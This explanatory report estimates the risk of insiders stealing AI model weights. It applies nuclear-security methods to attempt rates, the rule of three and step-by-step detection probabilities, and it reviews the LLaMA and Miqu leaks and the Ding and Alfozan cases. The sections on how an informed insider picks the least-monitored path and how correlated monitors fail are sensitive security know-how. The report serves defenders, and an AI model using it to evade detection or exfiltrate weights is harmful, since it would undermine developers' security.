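# Insider theft of AI model weights: estimating the risk, the timing of detection and the effect of collusion

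## Model weights, insiders and the safeguards used for nuclear material

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training and needs to run. A developer stores them as files, and anyone who obtains a full copy can run the model on computers the developer does not control. In an insider theft, someone the developer trusts, such as an employee or a contractor, takes a copy or helps someone else take one. Security specialists use the term "exfiltration" for moving a copy out of the developer's control.

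Few insider thefts of model weights become public, so nobody can estimate the risk from a long record of past cases. An estimate has to combine how many people could take the weights, how often one of them tries, and how likely the developer is to notice in time. Specialists in nuclear security have worked for decades on a similar problem, the theft of plutonium and enriched uranium by insiders, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

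### What weights are and what a thief gains

A model turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs. People working in security usually use "weights" to mean all the parameters a model learns, as does the American research organisation RAND (2024) in its study of how to protect them.

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, or two terabytes at two bytes. RAND described the most advanced models of 2024 as reaching terabytes, relying on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, and expected them to grow substantially. It also assumed that the size of the files makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says that the files are huge but trivial to copy for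 someone with unthrottled access. Both can be true, because a large file is conspicuous only where traffic is measured or limited.

A thief avoids the cost of training the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief needs neither the training data nor the computers used for training. The thief still needs computing power for inference, the running of a finished model, which RAND put at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The architecture is a small piece of information that an engineer can memorize, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

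*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of weights with the theft of the methods used to build models. Weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", because the thief can run the model or fine-tune it (train it a little further to change its behaviour) without doing any research. Methods give the thief the capacity to build later models, but weights reveal only some of those methods. A stolen copy therefore probably loses value as newer models appear, though any dangerous capability it has remains dangerous.

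Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that a developer can gather weights on secured servers, whereas methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The risk of theft is therefore easier to estimate for weights than for methods, since the developer can list where the files are and who can reach them. That list can be short because, according to RAND, most uses of a model do not require flexible permission to read the full weights. But the developer cannot lock a commercial model away, because it has to stay online for customers.

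### Who counts as an insider

The standard definitions come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civil nuclear programmes and advises states on guarding them. In the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a guide of 2020, an insider is an individual with authorised access to nuclear material, facilities, activities or sensitive information who could commit a malicious act or make one easier. Such a person has at least one of three attributes:

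- **Access** is permission to reach the areas, equipment and information that the job requires, including remote access to computers.
- **Authority** is the power to carry out operations, and sometimes to direct other employees.
- **Knowledge** is familiarity with the facility and its systems, which may be enough to get around the protections.

An insider does not need all of these. The IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who has little physical access to a site but could issue a counterfeit delivery order. At an AI developer, an engineer whose account can read the weight files has access, a manager who can approve an exception to the transfer rules has authority, and the designer of the monitoring system has knowledge. The manager and the designer count as insiders even if they cannot open the files, so the number of accounts with read permission understates the number of insiders.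 The IAEA also includes people who do not work for the operator but have periodic authorised access, such as vendors, contractors and inspectors. For a model that runs in a rented data centre, that presumably includes some of the data centre's staff.

The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as insider motives. On coercion, *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017) argues that anyone with access to a vital area might become an insider threat if terrorists took their family hostage, so clearances and mutual watching are not enough without technical measures.

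The IAEA sorts insiders by what they are willing to do. An adversary exploits an unwitting insider without that person's knowledge, for instance through a malicious link in an email. A passive insider knowingly supplies information to another adversary but takes no further part. An active, non-violent insider uses stealth or deceit, and may carry out the theft or help others by ignoring an alarm or opening a door. An active, violent insider is also willing to use force against staff. People can move between categories, and the IAEA warns that a non-violent insider may turn violent.

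According to the IAEA, a non-violent insider might risk being detected but would probably not risk being identified. Detection means that somebody notices an irregularity, while identification ties the irregularity to a person. An insider who is not identified when the alarm sounds may be hard to pick out later from everyone else with the same access. If the IAEA is right, a record that links every reading of a file to one named employee deters more than an alarm on an account that ten people share. The IAEA even counts a non-violent insider as neutralised once somebody has identified them.

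The IAEA offers no data for this observation, which assumes that the insider has something to lose by being named. Someone who plans to leave the country before investigators read the logs may not mind being named. It is safer to treat the observation as a plausible guess about most non-violent insiders than as a rule about all of them.

### Abrupt theft, protracted theft and collusion

Abrupt theft is the removal of the whole target, or a significant quantity of material, in a single act. Protracted theft is repeated removal, usually of small quantities, from one or more places. Nuclear specialists worry about protracted theft because every measurement has some error, and an insider who takes less than the error each time may never cause a noticeable discrepancy. The insider can carry each portion off the site immediately, or hide the portions on site and later remove them all in one abrupt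 theft. Model weights can likewise be stolen in one transfer or in pieces.

Protracted theft increases the thief's risk of detection, and the IAEA tells evaluators to allow for this when somebody repeats the same action many times. However, the insider can choose when to take each step and can pause to see whether anybody has noticed.

Collusion is cooperation for an illegal or malicious purpose, either between insiders or between an insider and an outsider. A passive insider is by definition colluding with someone, but an unwitting insider has agreed to nothing and so is not colluding, even if the practical effect is the same. The distinction affects the risk estimate because a plot among several people requires each of them to consent and keep quiet, whereas exploiting an unwitting employee requires only a mistake.

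### Detection, delay and response

Physical protection is the system of people, procedures and equipment that guards nuclear material against theft and sabotage. In its 2021 handbook on the subject, the IAEA describes three functions. Detection begins when a sensor or a person picks up a possibly malicious act, and is complete only when somebody has assessed the cause of the alarm. Delay slows the adversary, and response stops the adversary before the act is completed.

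The three fit together as a race. The defender wins if

assessment time + response time < time the thief still needs after the first alarm.

In a hypothetical theft, the thief needs another 30 minutes when a sensor trips. If the guards take 5 minutes to confirm the alarm and 10 more to arrive, they stop the theft 15 minutes before the thief would have finished. If confirmation takes 25 minutes, they arrive 5 minutes too late, even though the sensor worked. The example also shows why the IAEA counts only delay after the first detection as helping the response, since the time a thief spends cutting through a thick door unnoticed gives the guards no extra time to respond.

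This scheme does not suit insiders well. They can pass many barriers with their own credentials and may spread their actions over months in no predictable order, so the IAEA's guide on insiders says a timeline may not be relevant to the analysis. For computer systems, the IAEA expects delay to do little against an insider who already has privileged access. It advises operators to emphasise prevention and, to a greater extent, detection and response.

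Prevention includes measures that reduce the number of potential thieves or their opportunities, such as vetting and limits on access. The IAEA considers prevention difficult to evaluate quantitatively, whereas evaluators can often put figures on the likelihood of detection and the timeliness of response. The same imbalance affects estimates of insider theft of model weights. A developer can test its alarms with staged attempts, but no comparable test shows how many employees would steal. A record with no attempted thefts does not answer that question either. The IAEA warns in the handbook that the absence of any challenge to a protection system does not prove that the system has deterred one.

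### Physical protection and international safeguards

In the nuclear field, "safeguards" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. International safeguards are the technical means by which the IAEA verifies that states keep their commitments about the peaceful use of nuclear material. They mainly address diversion, in which a state removes material from peaceful activities to make weapons or for unknown purposes. Inspectors aim to deter states through the risk of early detection and do not guard the material themselves.

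Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, explain how much the physical protection of nuclear material differs from international safeguards. In physical protection, the defender owns the building and its contents, and the adversary is an individual or a small group, often with modest resources. Under international safeguards, the potential adversary is the state itself, which owns the building, employs the staff and can call on the nation's scientists. Fences and guards that help keep thieves out may therefore also help a state conceal cheating. Johnston and Maerli complained that officials confuse the two activities, partly because the United States government also uses "safeguards" for its domestic controls. They also wrote that no treaty covered the physical protection of material in domestic use, but this is out of date because an amendment that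 entered into force in 2016 extended the existing convention to such material.

Even so, the techniques overlap, most clearly in material accounting. The operator records what comes in and goes out to get a book inventory, then measures what is there. The difference is the material unaccounted for. Kikuchi credits this method with revealing a leak of plutonium solution at THORP, a British reprocessing plant, through long monitoring of discrepancies between shipped and received amounts. Because this was a leak, not a theft, and took a long time to find, the case is better evidence that accounting can reveal losses than that it reveals them promptly.

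Physical protection describes the adversary for model weights more closely than safeguards do, as a person with legitimate access who works against the owner. Its requirement that the response arrive before the theft is complete also applies to weights. Safeguards offer a way to set targets. According to Kikuchi, inspectors work to a quantity goal, roughly the amount from which somebody might make a nuclear explosive, and a timeliness goal, based on how long it would take to convert the material into metal components. An estimate for weights needs similar figures for how much of a file is worth having and how soon the thief could use it. Checking the inventory is less useful for weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

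Only two of the 32 experts whom RAND interviewed for its study of weight security were specialists in insider threats, which is also a practical reason to look outside AI. Nuclear specialists have had more cause to study the subject. Parker (2014), in *Researcher finds greatest dangers to nuclear facilities are sabotage and theft*, reported that Scott Sagan of Stanford and Matthew Bunn of Harvard had concluded that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The pattern may not hold for thefts that nobody has explained.

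### The quantities in an estimate

A common formula for risk, which the Nautilus Institute applied to insiders in nuclear command systems, multiplies the probability of an event by its consequences. For the theft of weights, the expected number of successful thefts in a year can stand in for the probability:

expected thefts per year = N × A × (1 − D × T)

N is the number of people who could take the weights. A is the attempt rate, the expected number of attempts per person per year. D is the probability that the developer detects an attempt, and T is the probability that detection, if it happens, comes early enough to stop a usable copy from leaving. The product D × T is the probability of timely detection. The formula gives an upper bound because some attempts fail undetected.

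Collusion has no term of its own because it changes the other terms. An accomplice who gives a false second approval lowers D, and one who works on the response team can lower T. The IAEA asks operators to plan their response assuming that someone involved in it could be an adversary. An attempt to recruit an accomplice may also raise D, if the person approached reports it.

The consequences of a theft depend on what the model can do, who receives the copy and whether the recipient has the computers to run it. They may be the hardest quantity to estimate. In 2024 RAND still described assessing whether a model poses a large-scale risk to society as a nascent field.

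## How often insiders attempt theft

A developer's access lists show roughly how many people could take the weights, but not how likely each of them is to try in a given year. Assessors have to estimate that likelihood from recorded insider crimes, which are few and mostly involve something other than weights.

### From an attempt rate to a probability

Suppose N people have access, and let r be the yearly attempt rate (the A in the earlier formula for expected thefts). Over T years, where T now counts years and is no longer a probability, the expected number of attempts is N × r × T. If people act independently of one another and the rate stays constant, then

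chance of at least one attempt = 1 − exp(−NrT).

The exponential is the probability that no one attempts theft. Each person has a probability of about 1 − r of making no attempt in a given year. For N people over T years, the combined probability is about (1 − r)^(NT), which is very close to exp(−NrT) when r is small.

This example uses an invented rate of r = 0.0001, or one attempt per year for every 10,000 people with access. With 1,000 people over 10 years, the expected number of attempts is 1 and the chance of at least one is about 63%. With 50 people over the same period, the expected number is 0.05 and the chance is 4.9%. The table gives the same figures for other invented rates.

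| Attempt rate per person per year | 50 people over 10 years | 1,000 people over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| 0.00001 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 39% | over 99.9% |

These are chances of an attempt, and some attempts fail.

The formula still works if some people are more likely to attempt theft than others, because r is then the average. But that average can change when a developer shortens its access list. Going from 1,000 people to 50 reduces the expected number of attempts by a factor of 20 only if the 50 who keep access are, on average, about as likely to attempt theft as the 950 who lose it.

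The assumption that attempts are independent is more doubtful. A round of layoffs or a foreign recruitment drive could raise the rate for many people at once, so that attempts cluster. Suppose, as another invented example, that two attempts are expected in half of all decades and none in the other half. The average is still one attempt per decade, but the chance of at least one in a given decade falls from 63% to 43%. In a decade when two attempts are expected, the chance of two or more is above 50%.

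Outsiders can rarely tell how large N is at a given developer. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that information was widely available inside the company and that anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. This is evidence about access to code and methods, but a company can share its code widely and still restrict the weights to a few people.

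### Leaks and thefts on the public record

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review on which more than 100 experts advised, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light between then and late November 2026.

Weights have leaked, however. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

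In both cases the developer had already handed over a copy, so nobody had to get one past the developer's controls. The Mistral customer's employee might count as an insider under the IAEA's definition, which includes contractors and vendors. But the people who could have leaked these models were the recipients and their staff, whom the developer neither employed nor monitored. Adding such leaks to the record of theft would mix a large, loosely supervised group with a small, closely supervised one. An assessor whose company shares weights with partners should estimate the risk of such leaks separately, and the LLaMA leak is a reason to set the rate high.

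Both leaks became known because somebody published the files. A thief who wanted to use a model privately, or sell it to one buyer, would have good reason not to publish them.

### The Google and OpenAI prosecutions

The nearest insider cases come from Google and OpenAI. Neither, as far as anyone has reported, involved weights.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the original indictment, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Prosecutors at first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the material to his own computer. According to the indictment, Google learned at the end of that month that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the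 head of a Chinese start-up. The company then reviewed his network activity and found the uploads, about 19 months after the first one.

San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that the stolen secrets concerned Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and does not list model weights among them.

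The authorities arrested Ding in March 2024. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the months he was copying files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to the order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him on the remaining counts to 12 months minus one day in prison. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five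 Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reported in October that the United States had imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him.

The OpenAI case is still an allegation. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that around 28 September 2026 he hid an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI found the device on 30 September. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, the day the company dismissed him. A grand jury indicted him on 27 October for intercepting oral communications, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. He has pleaded not guilty.

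By late November the government's position had become less clear. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or an agent of another country. A week later a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, because an engineer may have such material for his work. The judge, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

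OpenAI's denial about weights is narrower than some coverage suggests. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* quotes the company as having "no indications" at that time that the employee had inappropriately accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data. Constantin's report says flatly that none were taken. OpenAI issued its statement four days after the arrest, while the FBI was still investigating, so it is good evidence that nobody had found a theft of weights by then, but weaker evidence that none took place.

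The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme on tampering with AI models, mentions two other allegations against insiders. Yahoo accused an engineer in a lawsuit of taking hundreds of thousands of pages of source code, and an intern allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. Neither case was an attempt to steal weights, so the count for the attempt-rate model remains zero. But the cases make it hard to believe that the true rate is negligible, since employees who will take chip designs or source code might also take weights if they could reach them.

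### What zero known thefts can show

When nobody has observed an event, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate. If n person-years pass without an event (one person-year is one person with access for one year), the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. This follows from the formula above, which gives the chance of seeing no events in n person-years at rate r as exp(−rn). That chance is 5% when rn is about 3, and it is lower at any higher rate.

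Suppose, using invented figures, that 5,000 people across all leading developers have had access to valuable weights for three years, giving 15,000 person-years. The upper bound is then 3/15,000, or 0.0002 attempts per person per year. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 such people would have an 86% chance of at least one attempt in ten years. The industry is so young that even a complete record would cover too few person-years to rule out rates that matter.

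The record is also unlikely to be complete, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the theft can go unnoticed. The rule of three is valid only if every event is observed. If only a fraction p of attempts becomes public, the rate of public attempts is p × r, and the bound on the true rate r becomes 3/(p × n). In the same invented example, p = 0.1 raises the bound from 0.0002 to 0.002. Nobody knows p for weights, and if p could be close to zero, the absence of known cases puts no useful limit on the attempt rate.

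Attempts can go unrecorded because the developer never notices them or settles them privately to protect its reputation. Failed attempts are probably the least visible, because an employee stopped by a security control may appear to have made a mistake. Records for recent years are also less complete than they seem, because theft can go undetected for months. At the end of 2022, Google's investigators would have recorded no theft by Ding, although he had been uploading files for seven months.

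A developer can estimate the rate better from its own data than an outsider can from public reports, because it can count the attempts its controls blocked and the violations it handled internally. It can also stage attempts to estimate what share of real ones it would notice. Measuring p in this way makes the bound meaningful, although the bound will still be loose for a company where few people have access. For example, if 50 people were monitored perfectly for ten years without an incident, the 500 person-years of data would give an upper bound of 0.006 per person-year, well above every rate in the table.

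### Base rates from espionage

Spying by people with security clearances is a similar crime with a much longer record. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Department of Defense, has compiled cases for decades. Katherine Herbig's study for the centre, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 people, or about three a year.

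The US government counted roughly 4.2 million people eligible for access to classified information in October 2015. Three cases a year among 4.2 million people is about 0.7 cases per million person-years. This estimate is crude, because the number of clearances changed over the period and some of the 209 people held none, but correcting for this would probably still give a rate near one in a million. At 0.7 per million, 1,000 people over ten years would have a 0.7% chance of producing an attempt, compared with 63% at the illustrative rate of 0.0001 per person per year.

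That figure is too low for theft of model weights. Herbig could count only spies who were caught. Robert Hanssen worked for the FBI, whose job includes catching spies, yet he sold secrets to Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The 4.2 million also include many people who never handle anything a foreign intelligence service would try hard to obtain. Suppose that nine spies escape notice for each one on the list, and that all of them come from the tenth of cleared staff with the most valuable access. Both numbers are invented, but together they would multiply the rate by 100, to about 0.00007, which is close to 0.0001.

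Whether the estimate is reassuring or alarming depends largely on two corrections that nobody has measured. People who can copy the complete weights of a leading model resemble the well-placed tenth more than the average clearance holder, which favours the higher estimate.

Other differences suggest that attempts are more likely at AI developers than among clearance holders. Clearance holders have passed a government background investigation, and most employees of AI developers presumably have not. American spies have faced life imprisonment, whereas Ding received less than a year, although how much penalties deter insiders is a separate question. Two differences suggest the opposite. Foreign services spent the Cold War cultivating people with clearances but have had only a few years to cultivate AI companies' staff, and a stolen model goes out of date faster than many state secrets. On balance,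 one in a million looks like the low end of a plausible range and so a poor central estimate.

The record does not rule out a rate as high as one in a thousand. Across the whole range of possible rates, the risk over ten years runs from 1% to near certainty for 1,000 people, and from 0.05% to 39% for 50 people. Those ranges are wide, but the shorter access list has a lower risk at every rate, so the developer can act on the comparison without knowing the exact rate.

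### Motives and recruitment by states

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what developers should report to regulators, lists personal grievances, misguided ideology and work for foreign adversaries among the reasons an insider might go rogue. Ding's motive looks more like business ambition. His uploads began in May 2022, and prosecutors placed his talks about a senior post at a Chinese company around June. He later told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm* reported the indictment's claim that a China-based company paid him $14,800 a month from June 2022, which, if the dates are right, was after he started copying.

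High pay may not protect an AI developer much from its own staff. Alfozan earned $385,000 a year and received a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. If the charge against him is true, that pay did not prevent the offence. Herbig's earlier PERSEREC study (2008) found that about 80% of American spies since 1990 had received no payment for spying. Financial trouble in an employee is still worth noticing, but screening mainly for debt would miss people who act out of loyalty to another country or because they hope to start a company.

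States have an obvious interest in weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that a rival who steals them could erase years of technological advantage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those who work with a state's intelligence service. It is much less clear how often states try to recruit such people. Prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly encouraged Alfozan to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his stock vested. But offering an engineer a job is legal and common, and the prosecutors later said they knew of no evidence that he had acted for a foreign government.

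Herbig's 2008 study found that two-thirds of American spies since 1990 had volunteered rather than been recruited. An attempt rate has to include both groups, but cutting the number of people with access affects them differently. If employees volunteer at a steady rate, a developer that gives fewer people access will have fewer volunteers. But a foreign service that wants a particular model can concentrate its recruiting on those who still have access, which raises the rate of attempts per person.

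Adding a term that does not depend on N can allow for this. Let s be the number of attempts per year that states would bring about however long the list is, so that the expected number of attempts becomes (N × r + s) × T. With r = 0.0001 as before and an invented s of 0.02 per year, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years is 70% for 1,000 people and 22% for 50. Without the extra term, the chance falls from 63% to 4.9%. Shortening the list still helps a great deal, but the plain formula overstates the benefit if a determined state is among the adversaries. The value of s would probably fall somewhat with N, since an intelligence service that needs one willing person is less likely to find one among 50 candidates than among 1,000.

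### Screening

Screening lowers the attempt rate if it keeps likely thieves away from the weights, but likely thieves are very rare. Suppose that one of 1,000 employees will attempt a theft in the next ten years, and that a background check flags 80% of such people and 5% of everyone else. These accuracy figures are invented, and generous for a check that tries to predict a crime years ahead. The check would have an 80% chance of flagging the future thief but would also flag about 50 innocent employees, so only about one in 63 of the people it flagged would be a real threat.

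Whether it is acceptable to flag 50 people to find one thief depends on what the developer does with the flags. Dismissing all 50 would be unjust and would probably create some of the grievances that lead to theft. Moving them to work that does not require access to the weights would do much less harm, especially if few jobs require it.

Foreign ties illustrate the difficulty. Ding came to the United States from China as a student and became a permanent resident in 2021. *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, by Metz and Mekelburg, describes a filing in which Alfozan's lawyers said he had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years. A background check would have found these ties, but it would also have found similar ones for many engineers who have never taken anything. A developer that rejected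 everyone with such ties would lose many honest employees and would still be exposed to thieves who have no such ties.

A check at hiring also can't detect an intention to steal that forms later. Ding had worked at Google for about three years when the uploads began, and Alfozan had been at OpenAI for 14 months when, according to prosecutors, he planted the recorder. If half of all insider thieves decide to steal only after they join, a check that catches 80% of the others prevents at most 40% of attempts.

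Checks during employment can find more than checks before hiring. Prosecutors said that Ding never told Google about his links to the two Chinese companies, although he was pitching one of them to investors while still employed there. A rule requiring people with access to weights to declare outside business interests, along with occasional searches for undeclared ones, might have exposed him before he resigned. Such checks take time and intrude on employees' privacy, which is another reason to keep the access list short. A developer can review 50 people thoroughly every year but would struggle to review 1,000 as well.

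## The chance of catching one insider, step by step

Screening will not stop every thief, so an estimate also needs D, the probability that the developer detects an attempt. Few people could sensibly estimate D for a whole theft, so nuclear evaluators divide an imagined theft into steps, estimate the chance of detection at each one and combine the results.

### Setting out a scenario

The IAEA calls this approach scenario analysis and considers it an effective way to evaluate protection against insiders. The evaluator pairs one type of insider with one target, then lists the actions the insider would have to take and where each would happen. The evaluator then lists every protective measure the insider could meet and considers how the insider's access, authority and knowledge might weaken each one.

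At an AI developer, the evaluator might pair an engineer whose account can read the weights with the files of the newest model. The engineer would have to copy the weights, move the copy to a machine with an outside connection and send it out. The measures against these steps might be a log of file access and monitors on internal transfers and outgoing traffic. A technician at a rented data centre needs a separate scenario because both the actions and the measures would be different. A developer with six types of insider and four places where it keeps weights has 24 pairs to examine, and each insider may have several ways to take each step.

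The chance of detecting an insider at each step depends on two probabilities. A worksheet from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States lists them as the probability of detection, which is the chance that a sensor or a person notices something, and the probability of assessment, which is the chance that somebody correctly judges the cause of the alarm. Evaluators rate both from very low to very high. If the ratings are replaced with numbers, multiplying them gives the overall chance of detection at that step. For example, if a monitor notices an action 60% of the time and analysts recognise half of those alarms as genuine, the overall chance is 30%.

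### Combining the steps

A thief escapes detection only if the developer misses every step. If the steps are independent, the chance of that is the product of the chances of a miss at each one. The probability of detecting the theft is therefore

P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

where p_i is the probability of detection at step i, including assessment, and ∏ means that the terms for all the steps are multiplied together. Al-Ayat, Judd and Renis (1986), in *The Safeguards Evaluation Method for Evaluating Vulnerability to Insider Threats*, used this formula at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. They divided a theft of nuclear material into three stages: acquiring the material, removing it from the area where staff handle it, and taking it off the site.

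Suppose the engineer's three steps have detection probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The chance of missing all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, so the chance of detection is 72%. Protection is layered because measures that each catch at most half of thefts can together catch most of them.

In the same example, the chance of catching the insider depends heavily on the people who review alarms. If 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are only the chances that a monitor notices something, and analysts wrongly dismiss half of all genuine alarms, the chances of detection at the three steps fall to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.25, and the overall chance of catching the insider is 43%.

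Neither the order of the steps nor the time between them affects the product. This makes the calculation suitable for insider theft, since the IAEA cautions that insiders' acts may not follow a predictable path or timeline. ORNL's worksheet for outsiders has columns for the time each step takes, but its worksheet for insiders does not. Because the calculation leaves out time, P includes detection at any step, even if the alarm comes too late to stop the copy.

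A long gap between steps can also make each one harder to recognise. *Developing Vulnerable Paths and Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), a course from Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, distinguishes a continuous theft from one spread over months. When the theft is spread out, the chances of detection at each step may not reinforce one another. An odd file access in March and an unusual transfer in September might look suspicious together, but an analyst who sees only one of them may dismiss it.

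### The path that suits the thief best

An insider can usually complete a stage of the theft in more than one way, and may know which way is safest. Al-Ayat and colleagues assumed that the thief picks the strategy with the lowest chance of detection at every stage. They illustrated this with two kinds of employee at a nuclear plant, an operator and a custodian. The table gives the lowest chance of detection that each could achieve at each stage.

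| Employee | Acquiring the material | Leaving the handling area | Leaving the site | Overall chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 42% |
| Custodian | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 71% |

The operator had two ways to acquire the material, one with a detection probability of 0.80 and the other with 0.20. No well-informed operator would choose the first way, so raising its probability to 0.99 would cost money and leave the overall chance of detection at 42%. Raising the 0.20 to 0.80 would lift the overall chance to 86%. Similarly, a developer that adds a second monitor to its best-guarded server while an old backup remains poorly watched is spending money on the route a well-informed insider would avoid.

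Al-Ayat and colleagues also averaged the figures for the two employees, giving the operator five times the custodian's weight, and got 47%. That average is the right D in the formula for expected thefts if the weights match how often each type of employee attempts theft. A foreign intelligence service that can choose whom to recruit would look for an operator, so the operator's 42% is the better figure for that adversary.

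In 1989 Livermore and Sandia turned this kind of analysis into a program for the US Department of Energy, called the Analytic System and Software for Evaluating Safeguards and Security (ASSESS). *An Overview of ASSESS* (Al-Ayat, Cousins and Matter, 1989) describes its six modules, one of which deals with insiders. A user of the Insider module first defines the types of insider at the site and gives their levels of access and their authority. *A Comprehensive Method for Evaluating Safeguards Against the Insider Threat* (Renis, Saleh and colleagues, 1989) explains that the user also enters any procedures that affect a theft across several layers of protection.

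The module then draws on a database of theft strategies and of ways to defeat each protective measure. According to *Developing a database for helping evaluate safeguards effectiveness against insider adversaries*, each entry's probability depends on the material, the measure, the insider's attributes and the method of defeat. *A new insider vulnerability assessment model* describes an earlier version, in which equations determine which strategies are open to which insider. For each type of insider, the program finds the scenario with the lowest chance of detection and reports that chance. The user can then examine the scenario in detail, including the method the program selected against each measure.

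The database was meant to make results comparable, so that analysts at different plants would give the same lock the same score. But an error in the database would carry over to every site that used it. No public database of this kind appears to exist for model weights, so each developer has to find its own probabilities.

*Evaluating safeguards effectiveness against protracted theft of special nuclear material by insiders* explains that the early form of the module covered only the timely detection of abrupt theft by a single non-violent insider. In 2008, Durán and Wyss reported in *Probabilistic Basis and Assessment Methodology For Effectiveness of Protecting Nuclear Materials* that they still used ASSESS for non-violent insiders, because the newer program that had replaced it for most purposes could not yet fully analyse them.

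Taking the lowest chance of detection at each stage finds the weakest path only if early choices do not restrict later ones. In the examples in Sandia's course, an early choice rules out some later ones. For example, a cautious first step might carry a 5% chance of detection but lead to a second step at 60%, while a riskier first step at 30% leads to a second at 10%. With these invented figures, the overall chance of detection is 62% for the path that starts cautiously and 37% for the other. An evaluator who judged each step separately would choose the cautious first step and miss the weaker path, so it is better to compare complete paths.

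The weakest path gives a cautious value for D because some thieves won't find that path. An engineer who steals on impulse probably knows less about the monitoring than one whom an intelligence service has coached for a year. But the developer can't tell which kind of thief it will face, and an estimate that holds only for careless thieves is a poor basis for protecting valuable weights.

### When the steps are not independent

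The 72% in the first example is correct only if a miss at one step does not make a miss at the next more likely. If the three measures fail together as often as their separate probabilities allow, the total chance of catching the insider is only that of the best single measure, 50%. This could happen if all three monitors miss the same kind of activity, or if the same analyst reviews their alarms and trusts the engineer.

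The Google case shows that the chances of detecting separate uploads can be far from independent. If each of Linwei Ding's 1,000 or more uploads had had an independent 1% chance of being detected promptly, Google would have had a better than 99.99% chance of catching at least one that way, but it took 19 months. Either the chance per upload was far below 1% or, more plausibly, the weakness that hid the first upload also hid the others.

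Repeated checks have the same problem. Ten independent reviews, each with a 20% chance of spotting a problem, would together have an 89% chance of finding it. But Durán and Wyss cite research on nuclear power plant operators in which repeated inspections became less effective once the first had missed an abnormal condition. A reviewer who has accepted an unusual permission once will probably accept it again. Using a different reviewer or a different kind of check improves the chance of detection more than repeating the same review.

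Under the rule in Sandia's course, if an insider must get past several measures at a single step, the evaluator either takes the highest of their detection probabilities or combines them by an agreed method. For two measures that each have a 50% chance of detecting the insider, taking the highest gives 50%, while treating them as independent gives 75%. The lower figure is safer unless somebody has shown that the two measures work independently.

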